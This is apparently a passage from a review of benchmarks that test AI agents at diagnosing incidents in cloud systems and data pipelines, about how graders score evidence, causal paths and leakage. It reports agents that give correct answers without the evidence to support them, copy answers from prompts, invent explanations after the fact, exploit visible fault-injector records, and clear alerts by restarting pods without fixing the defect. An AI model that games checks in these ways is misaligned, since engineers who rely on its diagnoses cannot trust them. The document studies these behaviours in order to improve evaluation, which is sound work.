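An experienced engineer who reads "manifest unknown" may correctly name the fault at once. If an agent does the same, it seems harsh to call its investigation incomplete. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection but keep their rule, because engineers need to see the faulty setting itself before they change anything in production. This is a good argument about repair, since whoever fixes the image reference has to know its current and correct values. But it does not follow that the agent was guessing when it named the fault.

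*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents in companies check that an action is permitted, is more lenient. An agent that has established one valid reason to refuse does not have to check the remaining conditions, and low coverage alone does not count as a failure. The comparison is imperfect because one missing approval can be enough to justify a refusal, while a diagnosis usually has to rule out other causes.

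It helps to ask which other causes remain possible. *CDEG* (2026) applies a similar test to medical diagnosis, checking whether the evidence an agent saw favours the correct diagnosis over a plausible competitor. Wang and colleagues describe three correct diagnoses, all without closure, that get different results under this test.

In one OnlineBoutique case, the agent blamed an artificial delay in the product-catalogue service's code. It had seen the 90th-percentile response time rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and had found no relevant errors, but it never opened the source code, which contained a three-second pause. A slow network could produce the same rise, so on this evidence the answer was a *lucky guess*, and its coverage was only one-third.

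In a TrainTicket case, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001, and the agent confirmed that the connection failed. It correctly reported a wrong port. This was the most likely cause because MySQL databases normally use port 3306, but a stopped database would also have refused the connection. The agent had an *incomplete proof*, which it could have completed by looking up the port that the database exposed.

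The last case is a selector fault like the one in the currency service. The agent saw that the shipping service had no pods behind it and that its selector was "app=shipping_service". The agent never read the pods' label, which was "app=shippingservice". If it had already seen that the shipping pods were running and ready, skipping the label was a *justified shortcut*, because healthy pods with a matching label would have appeared behind the service. If it had not, the proof was incomplete, because the pods might have been missing.

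All three agents get a closure score of zero, although only the first was plainly guessing. If the audit's 22% share of guesses held for GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique, about one in nine of its correct answers would be a guess, far fewer than the 49% that lacked closure. This estimate is rough because the audit combined three models.

The 73% that stopped at a log line may not have been justified either. The audit covered only correct answers, so it left out agents that stopped at the same kind of line and got the diagnosis wrong, such as the TrainTicket agents that read "database is read-only" in the order service's log and blamed the order service. To decide whether agents can safely stop at a log line, a grader should take every run that stopped there and count how many were right. If 95 out of 100 were right, the shortcut is sound on that benchmark, but it may still fail on a system where another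 fault commonly produces the same line.

### The same gap in newer models

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, tested more recent models on the related task of finding faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs and tables that turn raw records into reports. In their running example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, though no program has raised an error. The cause is a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates, and the mistake passes through a payments table and a revenue table to the dashboard.

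The evidence path consists of those three tables. Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer a lucky guess if the agent inspected less than half of the path. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 68.8% of the time, and 14.8% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. For Kimi K3, the figures were 64.1% and 17.1%. Across the seven proprietary models, lucky guesses made up 14.8% to 23.1% of correct answers, and this share did not clearly fall as accuracy rose. These shares are not comparable with GPT-5's 49% on *Cloud-OpsBench*, because inspecting half of a path is much easier than achieving closure.

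The unsupported answers all came from incidents that included an explicit error, where they made up 75 of the 326 correct answers. When a value was silently wrong, as on the revenue dashboard, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence. In a pilot test with renamed columns, the error message revealed the offending column. GPT-5 was always right, but 92% of its runs counted as lucky guesses.

An agent that reads the column's name in an error message has a reason for its answer, so "lucky" is the wrong word for many of those runs. The result still supports the log-line explanation, which is that agents tend to skip the investigation when the error text points to the answer. Kwok and colleagues tested this by making the symptom description more general and withholding the logs, and both accuracy and the number of unsupported answers fell. Withholding only the logs barely changed accuracy.

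Graders of coding agents face a similar problem. *AgentLens* (2026) found that 122 of 1,136 coding runs that passed their tests (10.7%) used a weak process. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

### What evidence graphs cost

The average *Cloud-OpsBench* graph has 3.0 milestones, with 3.1 admissible sets of observations for each, or about 7,000 sets across 754 cases. Software replays each set to confirm that it works before people review the graph. The task is manageable because a snapshot contains a fixed number of stored responses, so software can search them all for other ways to see the same fact. A live system has no fixed set of responses to search. If a new version of Kubernetes changes how a fault appears, the team has to record the affected cases again.

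Kwok and colleagues avoid human annotation by deriving the evidence path from the injected fault, since their software already records which tables and programs depend on each other. But the grader accepts only one path. In 7 of the 64 tasks in their main test, an agent that followed a shortest route from the symptom to the cause could score below the 50% threshold, and the grader would then count a sound investigation as luck.

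A smaller benchmark could list only the observations that distinguish the recorded cause from the most plausible alternative, such as the memory leak in the payments incident. This would take less annotation and still catch lucky guesses, but it would not show whether the agent had seen everything an engineer needs for the repair.

### Checks that only serve the score

Any list of required checks gives agents a reason to run them whether or not they help. *Cloud-OpsBench* does not reduce coverage or closure scores for extra tool calls, so an agent could open every configuration file in every case and ignore most of what it read. Those extra calls would lower a separate score, evidence efficiency, which is the share of tool calls that return milestone evidence.

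*DataTrace* also calculates precision, the share of inspected objects that lie on the evidence path. An agent that opens 30 objects to cover a path of three has full coverage but 10% precision, giving a combined F1 score of 18%. This discourages indiscriminate searching, but it also penalises an agent for inspecting a healthy component to rule it out, which is often good practice. In the payments incident, for example, an agent could reasonably check whether the cart service is also failing, even though cart is not on the path.

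A better rule is to credit a check if its possible results would have led to different diagnoses. Reading the pods' labels in the currency-service case qualifies, because matching labels would have refuted the selector fault, but reading them again does not. The agent can help by recording its reasons as it works. *JustDiag!* describes a system that keeps a running record of the evidence, the alternatives it considered, the contradictions that remain and why it stopped. The record has to come before the answer. *DEPUTYBENCH* gives no credit for a justification written afterwards.

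An agent can still state reasons that played no part in its answer, so a grader should also test whether the agent uses what it finds. In a copy of the currency-service snapshot, the experimenter could add the missing label to the pods and restore the endpoints, but leave the agent's alert unchanged. If the agent runs the same checks and again reports a selector mismatch, it isn't basing its answer on what the checks found.

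### Failed investigations in ITBench

The evidence scores show which facts an agent failed to collect, but not what went wrong in how it worked. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 trajectories from ITBench, IBM's benchmark of IT operations tasks. They used MAST, a list of 14 failure patterns that Berkeley researchers had drawn from more than 1,600 runs of other agent systems. The ITBench agent was built on Codex and ran with three models.

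| Model | Trajectories | Mean recall of true causes | Failure patterns per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

All three models date from 2025. Gemini, the strongest, tended to make fewer kinds of error in each failed run. Its typical error was incorrect verification, in which the agent accepts its own conclusion without checking it properly, and this was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Kimi K2 had trouble deciding when to stop and either quit early or kept looping. In 92% of its failed runs, it also took a different step from the one it had reasoned it should take. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier parts of the investigation in 24% of its runs, compared with 7% for Kimi K2 and none for Gemini. An agent can meet a milestone by making an observation, but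 the observation won't help its diagnosis if the agent then forgets it.

Repeating steps was mostly harmless. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, and Gemini repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues point out that engineers often query a metric again to see whether a service is recovering. A repeated query can therefore be a useful check on a live system, but a snapshot always returns the same answer.

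The finding about verification is somewhat uncertain. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but later list it among the failures from which agents can recover. The label is also partly circular, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and accepts it has by definition verified incorrectly. The post gives no figures on how well the labels for these 310 trajectories agree with human judgement. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the original validation of MAST found a kappa of 0.77 between its language-model annotator and experts.

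Sebin and colleagues recommend that the software, not the model, decide when an investigation may end, and only after a tool has returned evidence such as a cleared alert. A cleared alert is evidence about a repair, so it doesn't help with an agent that only diagnoses. For that agent, the software could instead require an observation that rules out the strongest rival cause. The login-service agent would then have had to look up the database port before finishing.

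## Does the stated causal path connect the fault to the symptom?

An agent can collect all the facts it needs and still connect them wrongly. Suppose an agent in the payments incident sees the lowered memory limit, the crashed containers and checkout's timeouts, but reports that the crashes slowed down a server that payments shares with the cart service, and that cart then stopped responding to checkout, causing purchases to fail. The component and fault type are right, but cart was healthy throughout, and an engineer who believed the report would waste time investigating cart. To catch this error, a grader has to compare the reported propagation path with the fault's actual path.

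### How to label and score a path

A grader can treat the stated causal path as a graph whose nodes are the affected components and whose arrows run from cause to effect. These arrows often point in the opposite direction to the calls between components. For example, checkout calls payments, so a failure in payments travels to checkout.

*Beyond Fault Localization* labelled such graphs for 500 TrainTicket cases. Each edge required both a way for the fault to spread, such as a call between services or a shared physical resource, and abnormal telemetry during the fault. The graph combined all the paths from the injected service to the one that raised the alarm. One annotator prepared each graph, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected it. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the graphs, but kappa was only 0.59 because both accepted almost all of them. They also judged a finished graph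 instead of drawing their own, which makes it easier to overlook a missing path.

The study scores the agent's graph on nodes and edges separately. If *V* and *E* are the agent's nodes and edges, and *V*\* and *E*\* are the labelled ones, then

Node F1 = 2|*V* ∩ *V*\*| / (|*V*| + |*V*\*|)

Edge F1 = 2|*E* ∩ *E*\*| / (|*E*| + |*E*\*|).

In the payments incident, the true path runs from payments to checkout to the shop's front end, where customers see the error.

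| Path in the report | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| payments → checkout → front end | 1 | 1 |
| payments → cart → checkout → front end | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| front end → checkout → payments | 1 | 0 |
| payments → front end | 0.80 | 0 |

The reversed path gets full marks for its nodes, so a grader also needs the edge score. But Edge F1 heavily penalizes the last path, which only leaves out a step. A grader could accept its direct link from payments to the front end as shorthand, because the labelled graph contains a route from one to the other.

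The researchers compared nine agent programs running on Qwen3.5-Plus and also ran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The F1 scores in the next table cover only the cases where the agent named the right service.

| Agent and model | Right service | Node F1 when right | Edge F1 when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| OpsAgent, Qwen | 45.8% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
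| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

No agent scored above 0.67 on edges, even when its answer was right. Switching the model from Qwen to Sonnet raised accuracy at naming the right service by 10.8 points but hardly improved the causal graphs. OpsAgent named the right service only slightly more often than mABC, but its paths were far better when it did.

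When agents named the wrong service, Node F1 was 16–43% lower than in their correct runs and Edge F1 was 43–69% lower. They still recognised many of the affected services but seldom worked out which had affected which. One common cause was misreading telemetry by confusing the two sides of a call, which can reverse the direction of the fault. The researchers found this error in 86% of ThinkDepth.ai's 50 failed Sonnet runs and 61.5% of its 104 failed Qwen runs.

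### Possible paths and the path the fault took

A dependency map shows where a fault could travel. Riddell and colleagues measure "path validity", which checks only that each step in the agent's path follows a link in their map of the system. The path does not have to match the fault's actual route or start at the true cause. The false story about cart would pass if the agent listed the shared server between payments and cart, because the map links services to the machines that host them.

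Their results for ReAct agents on *OpenRCA*'s Market data show that a valid path can mean little. In the table, an agent succeeds if any of its top three hypotheses qualified.

| Model | Valid path | Right component | Right component and fault type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 73% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 30% | 24% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 8% | 33% | 8.3% |

In at least 71% of cases, Llama 3.3 gave a valid path but no fully correct hypothesis. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest path validity of the three but found the right component most often.

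The agents' tools help explain this, because one of them lists every simple path between two components. An agent can pick any suspect, request a route from it to the alarm and copy the result. The small Qwen model rarely explored the map and had to guess its paths. Path validity therefore depends heavily on whether the agent consulted the map. The measure can rule out impossible paths, but it cannot confirm that the fault followed the path the agent gave.

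Path validity also rose by up to 28 percentage points when Riddell and colleagues did not give the agents the alerts generated from request traces. The share of fully correct hypotheses rose too, but by at most seven points. They noticed that models given these alerts focused on calls between services and overlooked other links, such as shared servers.

### Reasoning forward from the injection

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the path a fault took using PAVE, a step-by-step protocol that starts from the known injection and reasons from cause to effect. An annotator who worked backwards from the alarm would face much the same problem as the agent, because checkout's timeouts, for example, could have come from payments, cart or the network.

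In the payments incident, reasoning forward would mean starting with the lowered limit and predicting its effects. Payments containers should die, and the record shows that they did. Checkout calls payments, so its requests should then start to time out, and they did. Cart shares a server with payments and might have slowed down too, but its response times stayed normal, so the causal path does not continue through cart.

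*OpenRCA 2.0* contains 500 cases labelled in this way. Fang and colleagues report averages across 11 frontier models.

| Requirement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The exact set of root-cause services | 20.7% |
| At least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% |
| At least one correct service, connected to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |

Fang and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows ungrounded diagnosis. It is 14.5 points, or about one in five of the cases with a correct service. The gap between 76.0% and 20.7% is much larger because, in more than half of all cases, the agent found a correct service but also missed another or named a wrong one. Since "at least one" does not penalise extra names, some of the 76.0% may reflect long lists of suspected services. The 61.5% is better evidence of diagnosis because the agent also had to connect the service to the symptom.

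Two public datasets use software to produce path labels, although neither includes a statement that it supplied the cases behind these figures. In *ops-lite*, an anonymous collection of 500 cases, the software starts from a registered description of each fault and lists the affected services layer by layer. In *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), also with 500 cases, it follows a fault for up to 15 steps. Software can label many cases with little effort, but if its description of a fault omits a way the fault can spread, the answer key will omit that route too, and an agent that finds it will lose marks.

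### Several true paths

A fault can reach the same symptom by more than one route. Suppose the shop's order-history page also calls payments, so the front end fails through both checkout and order history. The labelled graph then has four edges. An agent that reports only the route through checkout gives a complete and correct path from fault to symptom, but it has only two of the four edges, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67.

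An agent that gives one true route out of two would have an edge precision of 100% and an edge recall of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67. The best average F1 in *Beyond Fault Localization*, whose labels also combine all the routes to the alarm, is the same. Agents there may have reported one good path and left out the rest, but wrong links could equally produce that score. A benchmark can separate these explanations by publishing edge precision and edge recall as well as F1.

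Multiple routes from fault to symptom are common enough to matter. One case in the description of *ops-lite* has 13 affected services and 21 edges, while a single chain through 13 services would have only 12. In a sample case from the 635-case collection *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (OperationsPAI, 2026), overloading the processor of a hotel-booking system's search service produces three distinct path outlines.

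One complete and supported route from fault to alarm is enough to decide whether the diagnosis explains the alarm, but an engineer who has to estimate the damage needs all the routes. A grader can therefore pass or fail an analysis on whether it gives at least one true route, and report coverage of the whole graph separately. If an incident has two injected faults, each needs its own route, because a route from one does not establish the other. The first case listed in *OpenRCA2 v1*, for example, has root causes in both the "geo" and "profile" services of a hotel-booking system.

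Feedback loops are harder to label. If checkout retries every failed request, the extra traffic can worsen the payments crashes, so each service affects the other. *OpenRCA2 v1* and *ops-lite* both drop cases whose graph contains a loop. This simplifies scoring but removes a kind of incident in which the order of events matters most.

### Links that the telemetry does not show

A real causal link may leave no trace in the telemetry. *Beyond Fault Localization* also used RCA100, a set of 103 fault drills on a demonstration web shop, but kept only the 57 cases whose path had at least one link and telemetry to support every link. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but scores on the remaining cases do not show how agents handle links that left no telemetry.

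Agents often mistake missing data for a sign that a service is healthy. This error appeared in 30.0% of ThinkDepth.ai's failed runs with Sonnet and 44.2% of those with Qwen. In the payments incident, a container that has just died writes no logs and answers no requests, so a search for payments errors at 14:03 may return nothing. If payments normally writes 200 log lines a minute, the missing logs are a symptom, but the agent can recognise it only by comparing the period with normal operation.

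The grader should not count a link for or against the agent if the record can neither support nor contradict it, provided that the report presents the link as an inference. For example, if an unmonitored message queue sits between payments and checkout, the grader should accept a direct link between the two services, because the agent could not have seen the queue.

### A reference chain from data lineage

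The reference path for each *DataTrace* case comes from data lineage, the record of which tables and programs produce which others. Kwok and colleagues extract this record automatically from database catalogues and SQL code for 83 environments. Their software then injects one of 21 kinds of fault into a working pipeline, reruns the pipeline and records the resulting symptom. It also plants false leads, such as an issue report in the exchange-rate example attributing the symptom to the dashboard's own query. The software keeps a case only if the symptom can be reproduced, the cause can be found and the path is not trivial.

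*DataTrace* measures the investigation in two ways:

- **Evidence recall** is the share of objects on the reference path that the agent inspected.
- **Reasoning recall** is the share of steps in the reference reasoning that the agent both performed and justified.

Whether a correct answer counts as a lucky guess depends only on evidence recall. In the exchange-rate example, an agent that opened only the payments and revenue tables would pass because it covered two of the three tables on the path, even if it named the exchange-rate table without opening it. Reasoning recall could expose the missing step. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not prove the agent used what it inspected.

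The paper's worked example contains an inconsistency. One agent reads only the dashboard and the build log before naming the right table. The paper gives it an evidence recall of one-third, but the formula gives zero because neither item is on the listed path. The agent counts as a lucky guesser with either value.

Kwok and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B on this signal. The model made several attempts at each task, and the training favoured attempts that scored better than the others. Correct answers scored higher when the model had inspected more of the reference path. The table shows results on about 500 cases not in the training data.

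| Qwen3-30B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct root cause | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| Correct answers without enough evidence | 16.3% | 5.4% |
| Correct with enough evidence, as a share of all cases | 24.4% | 34.7% |

The gain in accuracy suggests that the model did not simply learn to open more tables. Two offline training methods reduced accuracy, to 17.1% for imitation of the reference paths and 22.7% for the other method, and about half of the remaining correct answers lacked evidence. The imitation figures need caution because the paper also reports correct but unsupported answers in 20.0% of all cases for that method, which is impossible if only 17.1% of its answers were correct.

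It is less clear how far the improvement carries over. In a related experiment, software kept choosing new training tasks on which the model tended to give unsupported answers. Qwen3-30B trained this way still got only 3.9% of cases (five of 128) right on the benchmark's main test. Its unsupported answers fell from three to one, too few to draw a conclusion. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B barely changed. Its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6%, and the unsupported share of its correct answers fell from 13.3% to 13.0%.

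### Answers that depart from the agent's own analysis

An agent's final answer may not follow the causal path it worked out. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* examined 640 diagnoses by Qwen3-4B, eight for each of 80 incidents in *OpenRCA*'s banking system. Every diagnosis included an analysis of how the fault might have spread, but in 433 (68%) the final answer departed from that analysis's conclusion. In 76%, the model justified its answer by citing a large anomaly score. Claude Opus 5 labelled each diagnosis twice, with a third judgment to settle disagreements, and the researchers reviewed all the labels.

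In one printed example, the model reasoned that the trouble might have started upstream, in the Apache web servers, but then blamed the downstream server Tomcat01 because its memory use was high. The true cause was IG02, which lies between them. The model would have been wrong even if it had followed its own analysis, so the 68% measures inconsistency, not how many errors consistency would fix.

The researchers next tested whether a worked example would help. They added a correct step-by-step diagnosis of a different incident to the prompt.

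| Worked example in the prompt | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Same root-cause component as the new incident | 56% |
| Same component, with component names hidden | 21% |
| Different root-cause component | 9% |

Hiding the names removed most of the improvement, which suggests that the model had not learned the method of diagnosis from the example. When the example had a different cause, 44% of the answers copied the component it named. A benchmark that includes solved incidents in its prompts should therefore use ones whose causes differ from those of the test cases, so that copied answers are not scored as correct.

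The training remedy targets the point at which the model chooses its answer. The researchers cut off the model's own reasoning at 30%, 45% and 60% of its length and had it finish each fragment 16 times. When only some continuations reached the right answer, they trained the model to prefer those. If all 16 were wrong, they gave the model hints, kept a correct continuation and removed the hints before training. A reviewing model discarded preferred continuations that misread the evidence or attributed it to the wrong component.

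The share of fully correct answers across *OpenRCA*'s three systems rose from 20% to 33% after training, using the same prompts. In one incident with a faulty server, the untrained model mentioned that server in seven of eight responses but chose it in only one, while the trained model chose it in all eight. These results show better decisions, but not how much the 68% fell. A correct continuation could still contradict the earlier path analysis, because the training pairs reward the right answer and the reviewer checks the continuation's interpretation of the telemetry.

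### Explanations written after the answer

An agent may also settle on an answer first and then compose the path in its final report to fit it. The agents in *Beyond Fault Localization* supplied their graphs when prompted after the investigation had ended, and they did not have to verify each link with a query. In 54.0% of the failed ThinkDepth.ai runs with Sonnet and 68.3% of those with Qwen, the agent claimed a link between two services without testing it in the request traces.

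A grader can detect such stories by requiring a source for every link. For "payments made checkout time out", the agent would have to cite a request trace that stalls at payments, and its trajectory would have to show that it retrieved the trace before answering. This is stricter than evidence closure, which can be complete even if the agent never connects the facts.

An altered snapshot, like the one suggested for the currency service, can also test a single link. To test payments → checkout, the experimenter would edit the snapshot so that checkout's calls to payments succeed and its calls to cart time out, with matching logs and metrics, then check whether the agent still reports the link. Kwok and colleagues have tried a similar test that hides evidence, but only in a small pilot.

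Path scores also need a baseline that shows how well an agent could score without investigating. To get one, the grader can give a model the dependency map, the faulty component and the service that raised the alarm, but no telemetry, and ask for the most likely path. In a small shop application with only one route from payments to the front end, the model would get full marks. If the model reached an Edge F1 of 0.60 across a benchmark, an agent's score of 0.66 would be little evidence that the agent had traced the fault.

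## Can an agent find the injected fault without diagnosing anything?

Suppose the experimenters caused the payments incident by lowering the memory limit with a fault-injection tool, and the tool left a record named "payments-low-memory-test" in the cluster. An agent that lists the cluster's objects could report the right component and fault type without reading any logs. This is leakage, meaning the agent receives information about the injection that would not exist in a real incident.

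A benchmark builder can judge whether a clue is fair by asking whether it would exist if the same fault had arisen by accident. By this test, the "OOMKilled" status is fair but the tool's record is not.

| Source of the leak | What an agent could find in the payments incident | Why a real incident would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection tools and their records | An object that tells the tool to attack payments | Nobody is running an experiment |
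| Names and labels | A setting named "payments-low-memory-test" | Engineers don't name a setting after the outage it will cause |
| Change times | Payments is the only component that has changed since the system started | Teams change many components every day |
| Unnatural code | In a memory-leak version, a line that does nothing but fill memory | Programmers usually introduce bugs while writing something useful |
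| The prompt | A list of possible faults that includes "memory limit set too low" | An alert describes only the symptom |
| Training data | A published copy of the case with its answer | The incident is new |

The first row has an exception. Some companies test their production systems by injecting faults, so an active experiment can be the true cause of an outage.

### Records, changes and hints

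Injection tools leave records because their makers had no reason to hide them. According to *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), tools such as Chaos Mesh exist to check that a system withstands a failure, not to test an agent that investigates one. *A Scenario-Oriented Benchmark for Assessing AIOps Algorithms in Microservice Management* (2024) describes a platform whose injector takes a definition of the fault's target, type, start time and duration, and writes a Chaos Mesh object into the cluster. An agent that can read that object may therefore have most of the answer without diagnosing anything.

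Incomplete clean-up leaves traces too. In live trials for *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026), alerts sometimes carried over from one trial to the next. If two agents work on the same case one after the other, an alert from the first run could point the second agent to the answer before the new fault has any effect.

Recent changes are harder to classify. Engineers routinely ask what changed before an outage, so an agent should be able to see that someone lowered the payments limit at 14:02. The clue is unfair if nothing else changed recently. If the builder deploys a fresh copy of the application before each injection, every object is about the same age except the one the experimenter altered, and an agent can blame the newest. Deleting the change history would remove fair evidence, so it is better to add ordinary changes, such as a new version of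 cart at 13:40 and a new logging setting for shipping at 14:03. The agent then needs telemetry to work out which change mattered.

The prompt can reveal that a fault exists. Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Promise and Pain*, ran agents on AIOpsLab with a deliberately uninformative prompt that asked them to check whether the application had any issues. Some runs had no injected fault, but their logs contained old connection errors because a database had started after the service that uses it. In these runs, agents processed about five times as much input per step as in faulty runs, and an agent correctly concluded only once that the system was healthy. Including healthy runs exposes agents that assume every test contains a fault.

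*SRE-Marathon* (2026) goes further and doesn't tell the agent when a fault begins. The agent looks after a live application while faults arrive on a schedule, and it has to detect each one from its effects. The same release and random seed always produce the same sequence of faults. This makes runs repeatable, but it also means evaluators should keep the seeds they use for scoring private.

An agent can learn published answers from its training data or look them up during the test. *SREGym*'s code is public, and Clark and colleagues list web search among Claude Code's tools. They don't report that an agent looked up an answer, but a builder should block such searches or at least log them.

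An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much seeing related cases can help. They gave three models solved *Cloud-OpsBench* cases with similar symptoms, none from the test set. Average joint accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on OnlineBoutique but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on TrainTicket. Learning from similar cases is legitimate, and on OnlineBoutique the agents also gathered complete evidence more often. Seeing the exact test case in training could help much more.

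### How AIOpsLab, ITBench and *SREGym* treat the injector

According to Clark and colleagues, the injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods, which an agent can find and switch off. Their own benchmark, *SREGym*, puts its injectors behind a proxy that agents cannot see. Clark and colleagues are describing competing benchmarks, but independent evidence supports part of their description.

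*Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* examines ITBench snapshots in which the official root cause is the Chaos Mesh object itself, which also appears in the evidence graph the agent reads. The paper's system solved all five of these cases, while an earlier version had solved none. The paper warns that this result measures the system's ability to select the injector's object, not its ability to recover a hidden cause from symptoms.

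An agent can also lose marks for naming the injection machinery. In *ITBench-AA*, which uses ITBench data, Artificial Analysis and IBM count a false positive if an agent names a Chaos Mesh controller, part of the software that runs the experiments, alongside the true cause. An agent may therefore have to name one part of the injection machinery in one test and leave out another part in the next, and neither task tests whether it understands the application.

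One public *ITBench-AA* task also has a root cause with a descriptive name, a network policy (a rule about permitted traffic) called "frontend-block-all-ports". An agent still has to find the policy, but the name reveals both the affected component and the effect. With a neutral name such as "frontend-policy", the agent would have to read the rule.

There is less evidence on AIOpsLab. Cornacchia and colleagues confirm that agents there can run shell commands and use Kubernetes' command-line tool, so they could look for an injector's pods. Cornacchia and colleagues describe no agent doing so in their paper's main text, but they were not looking for this behaviour.

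A builder can avoid part of the problem by choosing faults that don't need a running tool. Clark and colleagues object that chaos tools create symptoms, such as dropped packets or killed pods, which can be repaired only by stopping the tool. Six of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios use a Chaos Mesh schedule. A lowered memory limit, by contrast, stays in place after the injection program finishes, so the builder can remove the program before the agent starts.

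When a fault injector has to keep running, a proxy can hide it from the agent only if every route to the cluster goes through that proxy. *SREGym* also offers direct access to the Kubernetes interface for people who write their own tools, so the builder should check that the injectors are hidden on that route too.

Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, an agent can clear the alert by repeatedly restarting pods, without fixing the defect. They do not compare diagnosis scores with the injectors visible and hidden, and neither do Cornacchia and colleagues or *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, so their results do not show how many points an agent gains from a visible injector.

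Hiding the tool does not stop an agent from guessing how a tester might have caused the symptom. In one *SREGym* problem, a bad setting made services clear unused memory far too often. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and blamed a nonexistent network rule that added 150 milliseconds in each direction. Such rules are a standard way to simulate a slow network, so the agent may have been thinking about test methods, but Clark and colleagues say only that it fixated on the request traces.

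### Is spotting a three-second sleep diagnosis?

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang and colleagues withhold the fault plan from the agent and leave the cause out of the failure description. But the agent can read source code, and in the artificial-delay case described earlier, the ListProducts function in the product-catalogue service contains a sleep instruction that pauses it for three seconds.

The line is the true cause of the delay, and engineers do read source code, so the agent should be allowed to find it. But finding it counts as diagnosis only if the agent connects it to the symptom. One agent might trace slow requests to the product catalogue, open the function that handles them and see that the pause there accounts for most of the 4-second response time. Another might ignore the telemetry, open files until it found something odd and submit the same answer without having linked it to the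 slow requests.

The second approach takes many tool calls because the tools can list a service's files and open one file at a time, but can't search all the code at once. OnlineBoutique has 11 services, so listing the files of each and opening one file per service would take 22 calls, more than the 20 steps available in the main experiments. The later comparison of agent programs allowed 50 calls. A model might also remember OnlineBoutique's public source code and recognise the added line.

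The agent described earlier guessed the label "CodeArtificialDelay" without opening the code. The list of allowed labels may have helped, because "artificial delay" sounds more like something an experimenter would add than a programmer's mistake. Other code faults in *Cloud-OpsBench*, such as arguments in the wrong order, are more like ordinary mistakes.

A builder could make the sleep case harder to shortcut by replacing the sleep with slow code that has a believable purpose, such as looking up every product separately instead of fetching the list once. Alternatively, the builder could keep the sleep and add harmless ones elsewhere, such as a pause between retries in the cart service. An agent that searches for sleeps would then find several and would need the telemetry to tell which one is the fault.

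### Hard cases without an explicit clue

The hard TrainTicket cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* are at the other extreme. In these cases, the injection tool ChaosBlade degrades performance without leaving an explicit clue. Six of the eleven models that Wang and colleagues tested solved none of them, and the other five solved between 2% and 29%.

GLM-5.1 solved 58% of the hard cases on OnlineBoutique, which include code faults such as the sleep, but none on TrainTicket. The lack of a clue on TrainTicket may explain the difference, but TrainTicket also has almost four times as many services, and its hard cases involve a different mix of faults. The comparison therefore can't show whether agents succeed only when the injection leaves something to find.

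The evidence scores suggest that missing information explains only some of the failures. Qwen3-235B-A22B collected all the required evidence in 43% of the hard TrainTicket cases but solved only 6%, so it often misread evidence it had. GPT-5 collected all the required evidence in only 2% of the cases and solved none.

A direct test would inject the same delay into the same service twice, leaving the fault-injection tool's records visible in one version and hiding them in the other. If an agent solved 60% of the versions with visible records and 10% of those with hidden records, the records would account for the difference.

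A simulated fault can also lack clues that a real one would leave. In one *SREGym* problem, a simulated faulty disk returns intermittent read errors. Clark and colleagues criticise the agents for never proposing standard disk diagnostics. The criticism is fair if those diagnostics would show the errors as they would on a real disk, but if they would show a healthy disk, running them would lead the agent away from the answer.

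### Tests that a benchmark builder can run

The easiest test is to withhold the telemetry. The builder can start with the prompt alone, then add the names of the cluster's objects, their change times and finally the source code, recording the score at each stage. A jump in the score shows which addition gives the answer away. If a model repeatedly solves a case from the prompt alone, either the prompt reveals the answer or the model has probably seen the case before. This test misses some weak cases, because the simple rules that do well on older datasets use telemetry.

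Renaming tests whether the agent relies on familiar or telling names. The builder has to change each name everywhere, including in logs, code and the answer key. "Payments" could become "billing" in one version and "service-7" in another. A lower score with "billing" is a stronger sign of leakage, because the new name carries much the same information. With "service-7", the agent also loses the clue that the service handles payments, which an engineer would use too, so a lower score does not prove leakage. In the experiment with worked examples, hiding component names also exposed answers that the model had copied.

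A decoy injection record shows whether an agent trusts such records more than telemetry. In the payments incident, the builder could plant an inactive record of an experiment on cart while cart's telemetry stays normal. If agents blame cart in 3% of runs without the decoy and 28% with it, the decoy accounts for about 25 percentage points of wrong answers. Only a final answer that blames cart should count as an error, because investigating cart is reasonable.

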